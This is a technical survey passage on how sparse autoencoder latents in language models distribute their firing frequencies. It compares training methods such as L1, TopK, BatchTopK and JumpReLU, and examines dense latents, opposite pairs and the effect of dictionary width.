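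Some concepts have no latent of their own because a combination of other latents represents them. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state, which together would identify New York City. No single latent's firing frequency would then reflect how often the city appears in text, so the histogram would include the two broader latents but have no entry for the city.

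In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write passages similar to those that activate a latent, then measured how often the latent fired on the new passages. Most latents in a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B fired reliably, but of 1,347 that seemed clearly interpretable, 82 fired on half the new passages or fewer. This reliability had almost no correlation with how frequently the latents fire in general (−0.06).

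In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased text and found that common latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active on 96% to nearly 100% of the paraphrases, while rare ones stayed active on 59% to 65%. But their common latents fire at least half the time, so they would often be active on unrelated text too. Their rare latents, with frequencies between 0.5% and 5%, would count as frequent in most SAEs. A latent that responds to particular wording should also stop firing when the wording changes.

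Even if the 59% recall figure is accurate, missed instances lower a latent's frequency by less than half, which is small compared with the thousandfold differences in frequency within one SAE. Splitting and absorption can have much larger effects, so they are better reasons to doubt that a rare latent stands for a rare concept.

### Latents as search terms

Search engines provide a practical test of whether a latent's rarity is informative. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, gives more weight to matches on rare words. If n of N documents contain a word, its weight is

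log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

With natural logarithms, a word in half of all documents gets a weight of zero, and a word in 1% of a large collection gets about 4.6. Clavié and colleagues applied the same formula to SAE latents, treating each latent as a word. This raised one text-search model's average score across 15 search benchmarks from 0.415 to 0.474 and another's from 0.521 to 0.526, but lowered a third's from 0.547 to 0.500. Scoring the latents with a simple dot product, which ignores rarity, did not work well. Weighting by rarity probably helps, but BM25 also adjusts for document length and repeated terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

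Many of the latents did not track a specific word. Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify all of them and checked 500 of its answers by hand. About a third tracked a specific word, such as "bridge", and about 10% tracked a narrow meaning, such as buying. Most of the rest covered broad topics, such as archaeology, which many different words can signal, so their firing frequencies have no obvious counterpart in a list of word frequencies. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) uses this difference between latents and words by replacing the word vocabulary of a neural search method with SAE latents, to get a vocabulary based on meaning.

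A more direct test would take many labeled concepts and plot the firing frequency of each one's best-matching latent against the concept's frequency in text. The concepts from the Sonnet study would be a good starting point if their mentions were counted more accurately. If a latent's firing frequency depends only on how often its concept appears, the points should lie close to a line of slope 1 on logarithmic axes. Absorption would move general concepts below the line, and firing on related text would move rare ones above it.

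## How does the way sparsity is enforced shape the distribution?

Two SAEs with the same width and the same L0 have the same mean firing frequency, but the firings can be distributed differently among their latents. In the most direct comparison so far, on Gemma 2 9B, two training methods produced a small separate group of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, while a third produced extra latents in the 1% to 10% range instead. The methods differ mainly in whether they penalize the size of activations, penalize the number of firings, or cap that number. None of the standard methods penalizes a latent for firing rarely.

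### The L1 penalty

Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, always with size a, and overlaps with no other feature. If the SAE has a latent for it with activation f, the feature adds on average

p × [(a − f)² + λf]

to the training loss. The best activation is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Because p multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on the best f. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result for a simple one-feature example. Under an L1 penalty, a weak enough feature gets no latent however common it is, while a strong one loses the same constant from its activation whether it is common or rare.

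A feature's frequency starts to matter when there are more features than latents. Giving a latent to a feature of frequency p and size a lowers the loss by p(a − λ/2)², where λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. If λ is 1, the reduction is 2.25p for a feature of size 2 and 0.25p for one of size 1, so the weaker feature has to be nine times as common to lower the loss equally. A narrow SAE therefore minimizes its loss by using its latents for features that are common and strong. Rare features also provide fewer training examples. Limited width and limited training therefore exclude rare features, and both limits would remain without the penalty.

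Real features overlap, and Wright and Sharkey's measurements only partly matched the theory. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on Pythia-70M, a small open model, then fine-tuned the decoder without the penalty and recorded how much each latent's output grew, which indicates how strongly the penalty had suppressed it. As predicted, weakly active latents grew more, with a correlation of −0.71 between growth and the logarithm of activation strength. But latents that fired often also grew more, with a correlation of 0.79 between growth and the logarithm of frequency, although the theory predicts no correlation with frequency.

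Noise may explain this, since Wright and Sharkey suggest that interference from other features causes a larger share of firings in rare latents than in frequent ones. Amplifying those false activations would do little to improve reconstruction, so fine-tuning would enlarge rare latents less. Whatever the cause, the penalty does not seem to have suppressed rare latents more than frequent ones.

The measurements leave out the rarest latents, though. In every layer except the last, the rank-frequency curve dropped almost vertically partway along, and the latents below the drop were effectively dead. These latents resemble the ultralow-density cluster. Since these SAEs were trained on the residual stream, such a gap probably doesn't require training on neuron activations.

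### Weak false firings

An L1 penalty depends on total activation, so many very weak firings add little to it. As a result, a latent can fire far more often than its feature occurs.

For example, suppose a feature of size 1 occurs on one token in 1,000, and other features add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the latent's input on every token. The table shows what happens with a ReLU at different biases, and with a threshold that sets inputs below 0.5 to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

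| Encoder | Firing frequency | Typical activation when the feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 50% | 1.0 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.2 | 2.4% | 0.8 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

With a bias of −0.2, the latent fires 24 times as often as the feature occurs. False alarms make up about 96% of its firings but only about half of its total activation, so the L1 penalty on them is small relative to their number. A more negative bias removes the false alarms but also halves the activation on real occurrences. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a similar sketch to argue that an SAE needs a threshold separate from its bias.

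There is good evidence that many firings in real ReLU SAEs are unnecessary. *Llama Scope* compares TopK SAEs with otherwise identical ReLU SAEs. TopK reduced L0 from about 150 to 50, and so cut the mean firing frequency to a third, with equal or better reconstruction. The paper attributes the improvement both to the removal of weak firings and to activations no longer shrinking.

Gao and colleagues found more direct signs of false alarms. They used a simple program to describe each latent with short token patterns. At the same width and a similar L0, these patterns predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's firings in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more wrong predictions. They also found that a ReLU SAE trained with a weak penalty and then restricted to its strongest activations sometimes reconstructed better than one trained with a stronger penalty to the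 same L0.

Gated SAEs were an early attempt to keep an L1 penalty without shrinking the activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two calculations. One, the gate, determines whether a latent fires, and the other determines how strongly. The penalty applies only to the gate's inputs, so it no longer reduces how strongly latents fire. The two calculations share most of their weights, which makes the encoder equivalent to one with a separate threshold for each latent.

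Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents per token as ReLU SAEs for comparable reconstruction. The ReLU SAEs in the main comparison had 50% more latents, to equalize training compute. Mean firing frequency is the average number of active latents per token divided by the total number of latents, so it was only about a quarter lower in the Gated SAEs.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which its input ranks in the top k. The cutoff changes from token to token because it depends on the inputs of the other latents.

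Requiring exactly k latents to fire on every token distorts firing frequencies in two directions. On a simple token, the k-th largest input may be very small, so some latents fire unnecessarily. On a complex token, a latent can have a large input and still not fire because k others have larger ones. If half of all tokens needed 10 latents and the other half needed 54, an SAE with k = 32 would have the right average, but each simple token would have 22 unnecessary firings and each complex token would lack 22 useful ones. About a third of all firings would be unnecessary.

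Gao and colleagues say that using exactly k latents for every token is probably not ideal, and that they would prefer to fix only the average. Allowing more latents after training does not solve the problem, because reconstruction improved slightly when the limit was just above the k used in training, then became much worse as the limit rose further.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead pool the budget across a batch. For n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest activations in the whole batch, however they fall among the tokens. Whether a latent fires would then depend on which other texts happen to be in the batch, so after training they switch to a fixed threshold:

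θ = average over batches of the smallest activation that BatchTopK kept

Every latent has the same threshold, θ, and a latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which its input exceeds θ. Whether it fires no longer depends on the inputs to other latents. Luo and colleagues used this scheme for all the SAEs in their 2026 study.

With BatchTopK, the number of active latents varied widely between tokens, from only one to more than 80. The marker that opens every text produced a peak at the low end, which makes sense because its activation vector carries little information. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues plotted how many latents fire on each token but not how often each latent fires, so their results do not show how BatchTopK changes the histogram of firing frequencies.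 The mean firing frequency is still k/N, as for TopK.

A TopK SAE can also switch to a threshold after training. *Llama Scope* does this so that each latent fires independently of the others, with a threshold that gives 50 active latents on average (L0). Unlike under TopK, this average can change on other text. On documents of up to 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as those in training, L0 rose to 55, so the mean firing frequency rose by 10%.

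The choice of rule barely affects reconstruction. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that switching a TopK SAE to a threshold lowered its explained variance from 0.858 to 0.851, and that a BatchTopK SAE improved very slightly. But individual latents can fire more or less often after the switch, so a published firing frequency is hard to interpret unless the paper states which rule was used when counting.

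### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own, θᵢ. If the input is above θᵢ, the activation equals the input, and otherwise it is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these SAEs to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Averaged over tokens, the penalty is λ times the average L0, which is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. Each latent therefore adds λ times its firing frequency to the penalty, however strong its activations are. In the earlier example of an isolated feature, adding a latent lowers the loss by p(a² − λ), which is positive if a is greater than √λ. Again, the cutoff depends on the feature's size and not on its frequency.

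The thresholds are difficult to train. On a single token, a tiny change in θᵢ almost never affects whether the latent fires, so the gradient is zero. The average loss does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold silences the latent on the few tokens where its input was only just high enough. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient of the average loss is

(Bᵢ − λ) × gᵢ

where gᵢ is the density of the latent's inputs at the threshold, and Bᵢ is the average of 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) over tokens whose input is exactly θᵢ. Bᵢ measures how much these borderline firings improve the reconstruction, and λ is what they cost. If Bᵢ is larger, training lowers the threshold and the latent fires more often. If λ is larger, the threshold rises.

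Almost no token has an input exactly equal to θᵢ, so the researchers estimate this gradient from tokens whose input falls within a narrow window around the threshold. They average 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) − λ over the batch, counting tokens outside the window as zero, and divide by the window's width to get the surrogate gradient. A very narrow window makes this estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside, and a wide one makes it inaccurate.

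The surrogate gradient may also slow the learning of rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens fires about once every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, and even then its input may fall outside the window.

The table summarizes the five methods.

| Method | A latent fires when | What limits firing during training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | its input is above zero | a penalty on total activation |
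| Gated | its input is above its own threshold | a penalty on the total of the gate's positive inputs |
| TopK | its input is among the k largest on that token | a budget of k firings per token |
| BatchTopK | its input is among the nk largest in the batch, or above a shared threshold after training | a budget of nk firings per batch |
| JumpReLU | its input is above its own threshold | a fixed penalty per firing |

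### Comparisons at equal width and sparsity

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. They counted how often each latent fired over about 10 million tokens. Among SAEs that preserved the model's predictions equally well, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. In very sparse SAEs, all three methods produced almost none.

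Gated SAEs, however, had about as many latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did, and considerably more when L0 was high.

Histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70 show the same contrast. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a small separate peak at high frequencies, while Gated SAEs instead have a "shoulder" of latents that fire on between 1% and 10% of tokens. The distributions differ in shape even though the mean firing frequency is about one in 1,900 tokens for all of these SAEs.

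Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents, but 79 such latents would together supply at least about 7.9 active latents per token on average. Since L0 was below 100 in all these SAEs, that would be at least about 8% of all firings.

The way each method penalizes firing may explain this. Gated SAEs use an L1 penalty that grows with the size of the gate's input, so a latent that fires often and strongly is penalized heavily. JumpReLU penalizes strong and weak firings equally, and TopK adds no penalty for firing, though each active latent takes one of the k places. Both should therefore discourage frequent, strong latents less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test this, but they suspect that Gated SAEs may already reconstruct about as well as an SAE can without very frequent latents. If so, discouraging such latents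 in JumpReLU SAEs would reduce their advantage in reconstruction.

A penalty on activation size can greatly change which latents an SAE learns, even at the same width and with almost the same L0 and reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, but among the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, the share with a close match in a separately trained SAE rose from 6% to 95%. They did not measure the effect on firing frequencies.

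Dead latents complicate the comparison on Gemma 2 9B. Gated SAEs trained with the original loss had about 40% dead latents at one layer, while TopK and JumpReLU had few. If 40% are dead, the rest fire on average 1.7 times as often as they would if none were dead. This could produce part of the shoulder if the histogram came from one of those SAEs, but it would not explain the missing peak above 10%.

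JumpReLU also makes it hard to match L0 exactly, because λ controls L0 only indirectly. Bussmann and colleagues criticize the JumpReLU study for comparing SAEs with noticeably different L0. Mean firing frequency changes in proportion to L0, so a gap of 10% or 20% would affect counts near a cutoff but would be unlikely to create a separate peak.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs to a chosen L0 by penalizing the squared relative distance from it, and came close to their targets, but this method can fail under difficult conditions. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained with a target L0 of 256 and random noise added to the latents' inputs. L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, and was 30% too high at another. Differences in firing frequency between these SAEs would mostly reflect their differences in L0.

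JumpReLU's separate thresholds for each latent seem to matter most when L0 is high. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly at low L0. As L0 increased, the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs became more similar to one another, and small sets of their latents became worse at identifying known concepts. JumpReLU SAEs deteriorated much less. The paper suggests that each JumpReLU latent can stay near the right threshold. With BatchTopK, raising L0 lowers the cutoff for every latent at once, which would add false firings throughout the dictionary.

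The shape can differ even among SAEs that all use a TopK rule. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* trains one SAE to reconstruct well with any number of active latents from 1 to 128. Its histogram leans toward lower frequencies than those of standard SAEs at k = 128. If the SAEs have the same width, their mean firing frequencies over all latents must be equal. So if most latents fire less often, either a few must fire more often or fewer must be dead.

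An SAE's L0 and dictionary size can guarantee that it passes a quality check based on firing frequency, whatever its latents represent. *Llama Scope*'s target is for fewer than 2% of latents to fire on more than 10% of tokens. With an L0 of 50, at most 500 latents can fire that often, which is 1.5% of its narrower dictionaries and 0.4% of its wider ones.

### Setting the frequencies by hand

In all the methods so far, training determines how often each latent fires. In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs, the researcher fixes each latent's frequency in advance. Latent i has a quota of mᵢ tokens per batch and fires on the mᵢ tokens where its input is largest, so its firing frequency in a batch of B tokens is exactly mᵢ/B. The quotas follow the offset Zipf curve that Ayonrinde had fitted to existing SAEs, scaled to give the intended L0 and rounded down to whole numbers.

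Ayonrinde's experiments on GPT-2 small used batches of 1,536 tokens and an L0 equal to 0.8% of the dictionary's width. For an SAE with 6,144 latents and the fitted offset of 6.8, the curve gives firing rates of about 93% of tokens for the most frequent latent, 7% for the 100th and 0.7% for the 1,000th. The last few hundred latents fire once per batch, or on 0.065% of tokens.

Training usually has two stages. The first uses Mutual Choice, which is essentially BatchTopK, and the second fine-tunes the SAE with quotas. During the first stage, Ayonrinde adds a loss called aux_zipf. It works like AuxK, but applies to "dying" latents, which fall well below the fitted curve, instead of dead ones. If the loss works, it raises the low end of the distribution toward the Zipf curve, so a good Zipf fit afterward would partly result from aux_zipf.

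Feature Choice SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but so did Mutual Choice SAEs, which have no quotas. The improvement may therefore come from letting the number of active latents vary between tokens rather than from the Zipf-like frequencies.

Feature Choice SAEs also had no dead latents, but only because the quotas make every latent fire, whether or not it fires on anything relevant. If a latent must fire once every 1,536 tokens and its feature occurs once every million, it will fire about 650 times for each real occurrence. Ayonrinde recommends batches large enough for each latent to fire every few batches, which requires very large batches for wide dictionaries. With 16 million latents and an L0 of 32, a batch would need at least 500,000 tokens for every latent to fire once.

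The worse performance of the SAE with equal quotas is better evidence about the model, but it may partly reflect the training procedure. If that SAE also began with Mutual Choice training, its latents already fired at very different frequencies when the quotas were imposed. The quotas would then stop frequent latents from firing on most of the tokens they had learned to reconstruct, and force rare ones to fire where they were useless. Training with equal quotas from the start might hurt performance less.

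Ayonrinde also compared an SAE before and after training. The frequencies fell away from the Zipf curve at about rank 3,000 with the initial random weights and at about rank 24,000 after training. Much of the Zipf-like range therefore develops during training. This could be because the SAE finds features that have those frequencies, or because of the self-reinforcing early advantage that Ayonrinde proposes.

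*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation, which divides the latents into groups with different target firing frequencies. During training, the method adjusts each latent's bias to bring its firing frequency toward its group's target. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SAEs trained this way matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction among the methods tested, and their latents were more consistent between training runs than those of TopK SAEs.

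The histogram therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the language model. On the same Gemma activations, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs with nearly the same L0 have different histograms, and SAEs can reconstruct activations well with firing frequencies that a researcher chose beforehand. The poor result for equal quotas suggests that some distributions still suit the activations better than others. It is unclear how narrow the range of suitable distributions is, because Ayonrinde compared only two shapes, one of which was a curve fitted to existing SAEs.

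## Are the latents that fire on a large share of tokens real?

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly seem to reflect something real in the model's activations. When researchers removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, few dense latents reappeared. But a real direction can still be poorly described, and more than half of the dense latents in the most detailed study remain unexplained.

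Dense latents worried researchers because SAEs rest on the assumption that features are rarely active together, but two independent features that each occur on 40% of tokens would occur together on 16% of them. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens is also hard to describe, because those tokens rarely share an obvious property. Dense latents are few, but they can account for a substantial share of an SAE's firings.

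### Signs of an artifact

An SAE can reconstruct activations without finding sparse features by learning the activations' principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Nearly every token's activation has some component along each of these directions, so the matching latents fire very often. Gao and colleagues looked for this solution in GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, by averaging the firing frequencies of the 768 most frequent latents. Dense latents started to increase in number at around k = 256 and were common at k = 512. At k = 512, adding more latents also improved reconstruction much less than usual, as one would expect if a few hundred directions accounted for most of the reconstruction.

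An SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 must have many dense latents, because its latents fire on 25% of tokens on average. Most SAEs have a much smaller k, but a few of their latents are still dense.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that only some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B align with the main directions of variance. One pair covered most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents had little of their length in even the first five. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a less extensive workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with these main directions.

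Gao and colleagues also noticed that some of the densest latents had a partner with an almost exactly opposite decoder direction. One was the first-token latent, which activated strongly only at the start of a passage. Another fired on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves. The less frequent latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The researchers conjectured that training had failed to find the best solution, and that the less frequent latent served to cancel the other's false firings.

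But the position, first-token and repetition latents appeared repeatedly in GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, trained in different ways. This suggests that they come at least partly from the model, though a latent can recur without being meaningful. For example, the ultralow-density cluster in Nanda's SAEs had the same encoder direction for both random seeds, yet its latents did almost nothing useful.

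### A penalty on high frequencies

If dense latents are artifacts, one remedy is to penalize them more heavily during training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this in a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind. The update is better known for reporting that SAEs did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and that the team had decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

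Under JumpReLU's usual penalty, one latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs as much as 400 that fire on 0.1%. The researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so the penalty has the form

λ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/φ)

where φ is a frequency that the researcher chooses. Latents well below φ pay almost the usual amount, while those well above it pay far more. If φ is 10%, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens pays 1% extra, and one that fires on 40% pays five times the usual penalty.

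They kept the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty would also reshape the rare end of the histogram. The sum of the squared frequencies equals N times the squared mean plus N times the variance, so with the mean held fixed, a quadratic penalty reduces the variance and pushes all the latents toward the same frequency. The penalty would barely increase when a very rare latent fired more often, so the histogram would lose its very rare latents along with its dense ones.

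Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The combined penalty removed most of the dense latents and left the rest of the firing-frequency histogram almost unchanged. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with that of TopK and Gated SAEs.

The effect on interpretability depended on how they averaged the scores. They had a language model explain each latent and then predict its activations on new text. The plain average over latents, which a few dense latents barely affect, showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each latent by its firing frequency, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. In both kinds of JumpReLU SAE they examined more closely, frequent latents were generally less interpretable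 than rare ones.

These results don't show that the dense latents were artifacts. The penalty rewards an SAE for splitting a dense latent even if the resulting latents are no easier to interpret. With φ at 10%, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 2λ to the penalty, while four that divide its tokens equally add only 0.8λ in total, with no change in L0. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility. In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their update about the penalty, a reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace the model uses all the time. Splitting them would then take the SAE further from the model's features while improving its interpretability score. The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible.

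### Removing the dense directions

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested more directly whether dense latents come from the activations or from training. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. They then deleted the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. As a control, they deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

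At both widths, the new SAEs trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original SAE or the control. If SAE training always produced some dense latents, the new SAEs should have learned them from other directions. Nanda saw such replacement in the ultralow-density cluster, although he constrained the encoder and did not change the activations. Longer training did not remove the dense latents. Their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

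The control has a weakness, because dense latents probably account for much more of the variance than the same number of rarer ones. Deleting other directions that account for as much variance would have been a stricter comparison. The final layer is also unusual, because the share of dense latents is stable through the middle of the model but rises in the last two layers, where new kinds of dense latent appear.

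Even with a perfect control, we would not know what the deleted subspace contained. A dense latent could be a noisy mixture of many sparse features, and deleting its direction would remove that mixture too. The study acknowledges this possibility and also warns that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own features, because latents that are often active together can divide the subspace in many ways.

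*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, provides some evidence for this last possibility. It reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace therefore seems to be a property of the language model, while the individual latents, and presumably their exact firing frequencies, depend partly on the SAE's training run.

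### What dense latents respond to

The researchers then sorted the dense latents of existing Gemma 2 2B SAEs into six classes, using automatic tests whose cutoffs they chose by judgment.

| Class | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | When steering along the latent's direction changes the topic of the model's output, the change is the expected one more than 75% of the time |
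| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that least affect next-token scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component |

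Several of these classes would be dense in any accurate description of the model. Every token has a position in its sentence, and a large share of words are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The paragraph latents also seem to track more than formatting, since they did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks.

The nullspace latents are good evidence that the model uses some of its dense directions. Just before predicting the next token, Gemma rescales its activation vector to a standard length. A large component in a direction that barely affects the scores therefore shrinks the other components, which makes the prediction less confident. Removing the direction of one pair of these latents made the model more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the rescaling was held fixed, as expected if the latents act through it. Some other nullspace latents had little effect on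 confidence, so this explanation does not cover all of them.

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text, but their apparent meaning changes from one document to the next. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. The researchers steered the model toward one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which latent's passages the output resembled. Across the 11 most responsive pairs, the judgment was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere. These latents may act as a register for the current topic, which would be in constant use and have no fixed meaning, although the researchers could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

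The alphabet class shows how arbitrary the 10% cutoff can be. In the final layer, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, but only 21 of them are dense. The others have a similar effect but fire less often, and their effect is often on tokens with a longer prefix such as "br". Those 21 make up about 20% of the dense latents in that layer, and nullspace latents make up another 40%. Across the model, however, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents.

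### Why they come in opposite pairs

Opposite partners are much more common than Gao and colleagues' examples suggest. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compares each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. The latent's score is the largest product, and two latents whose encoder and decoder directions are both exactly opposite score 1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for GPT-2 and Gemma.

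Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that such pairs are the best solution available to an SAE rather than a failure to find it. Suppose the model stores a quantity x, such as the position in a text, along a single line. Latents can't be negative, so the SAE represents x as an offset b plus one latent's activation minus another's. The L1 penalty on each token is then |x − b|, which is smallest on average when b is the median of x. One latent fires for values above the median and its opposite fires for values below it, so neither fires on more than half of all tokens. If x is at its minimum on more than half the tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough.

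The derivation assumes an L1 penalty and ideal activations, whereas the pairs were found in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Similar reasoning can apply when an SAE limits the number of firings. If x follows a bell curve and neither latent fires within 0.4 standard deviations of the mean, a range that covers about 31% of tokens, then each latent fires on about 34%. A single latent with its offset at the bottom of the range of x would fire on nearly every token. The two position latents in GPT-2, which fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens, look like such a pair, although Gao and colleagues did not report whether the latents' directions are opposite.

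The first-token latent fits Dorrell's rule less well. First tokens are rare, so one latent should be enough, and the conjecture about failed training remains reasonable in that case. The conjecture is less convincing for dense pairs in general, because a partner can cancel a false firing only if both latents fire on the same token, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two latents in a pair never do.

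An opposite pair could also be two separate features that point in opposite directions along the same line. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small artificial model that stored pairs of features this way, with cosine similarities of about −0.9999. Two dense features could share a line only if they were almost never active at the same time, as with the competing topics of the context-binding pairs.

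A different kind of SAE could represent the whole line with one latent. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes keeping the k activations largest in absolute value, so a latent can be negative as well as positive. Two opposite latents that each fire on 35% of tokens would then become one that fires on 70%. The L0 would stay the same, but the histogram would have fewer dense latents, each firing more often.

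Most latents don't seem to need a negative side. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the 64 most strongly activating latents in SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative. Only five were truly two-sided in the middle of Pythia-1B's residual stream, and at most one in the middle of SmolLM3-3B's. But the paper selected latents by strength, not frequency, so it may have missed many dense ones.

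### A separate channel for dense structure

If dense latents come from a small subspace that was never sparse, an SAE should need fewer of them when another component handles that subspace. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by training SAEs alongside a linear component that could pass 24 numbers per token with no sparsity limit. This cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same L0, small sets of the remaining latents also became better at identifying known concepts.

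The linear component had learned roughly the top principal components, along with a few unusually large entries of the activation vector. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that few dense latents align with principal components, because that analysis covered only the first five, while the linear component had 24 directions.

Deleting what the component had absorbed raised the model's prediction loss 7.5-fold, while deleting the top 24 principal components, which cover nearly the same subspace, raised it only 2.8-fold. The absorbed part therefore seems to contain information that the model relies on. Large deletions can also damage a model by producing activations unlike those it was trained on, but that would not easily explain such a difference between two similar subspaces.

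Ordinary latents represented this information poorly. When Deng and colleagues deleted the 787 sparse latents that best matched the absorbed subspace, the loss rose only 2.9-fold. Deleting 2,048 latents related to exam-question topics barely affected how well the topic could be identified, while deleting the absorbed part reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance. Even in the best case, about 16% of the dense latents remained, so 24 shared directions do not account for all of them.

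## What happens to the distribution when the dictionary gets wider?

The typical latent in a wider dictionary fires less often, and part of that drop would occur regardless of what the latents represent. Researchers have found new rare features among the extra latents, but also fragments of common features and many dead latents. It is still unclear what share of the extra latents falls into each group, so a histogram that extends to lower frequencies is weak evidence that the wider dictionary has captured new rare features.

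### What follows from arithmetic alone

The mean firing frequency is L0/N, so doubling the width N halves it if L0 stays the same.

A drop in firing frequency implies little by itself. Suppose a researcher duplicates every latent in a finished SAE, and a coin toss decides which of the two copies fires whenever the original would have. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but every latent fires half as often, so the whole histogram moves left by a factor of two.

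An SAE can use extra latents in four ways, which affect the histogram differently.

| Use of the extra latents | What happens to the existing latents | Where the extra latents appear |
|---|---|---|
| New rare features | Almost nothing | At the rare end |
| Splitting | Each is replaced by several rarer ones | Below the latents they replace |
| Tiling a continuous feature | Each covers a smaller range of values | Around a frequency that keeps falling |
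| Death | Nothing | Nowhere |

In tiling, latents divide up a continuous range. For example, a model might represent the time of year as a position on a circle, with no natural division into separate features. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents that each respond to a long arc, or with many that each respond to a short one. Tiling therefore has no obvious end, whereas splitting ends when the SAE has a latent for each distinction the model makes.

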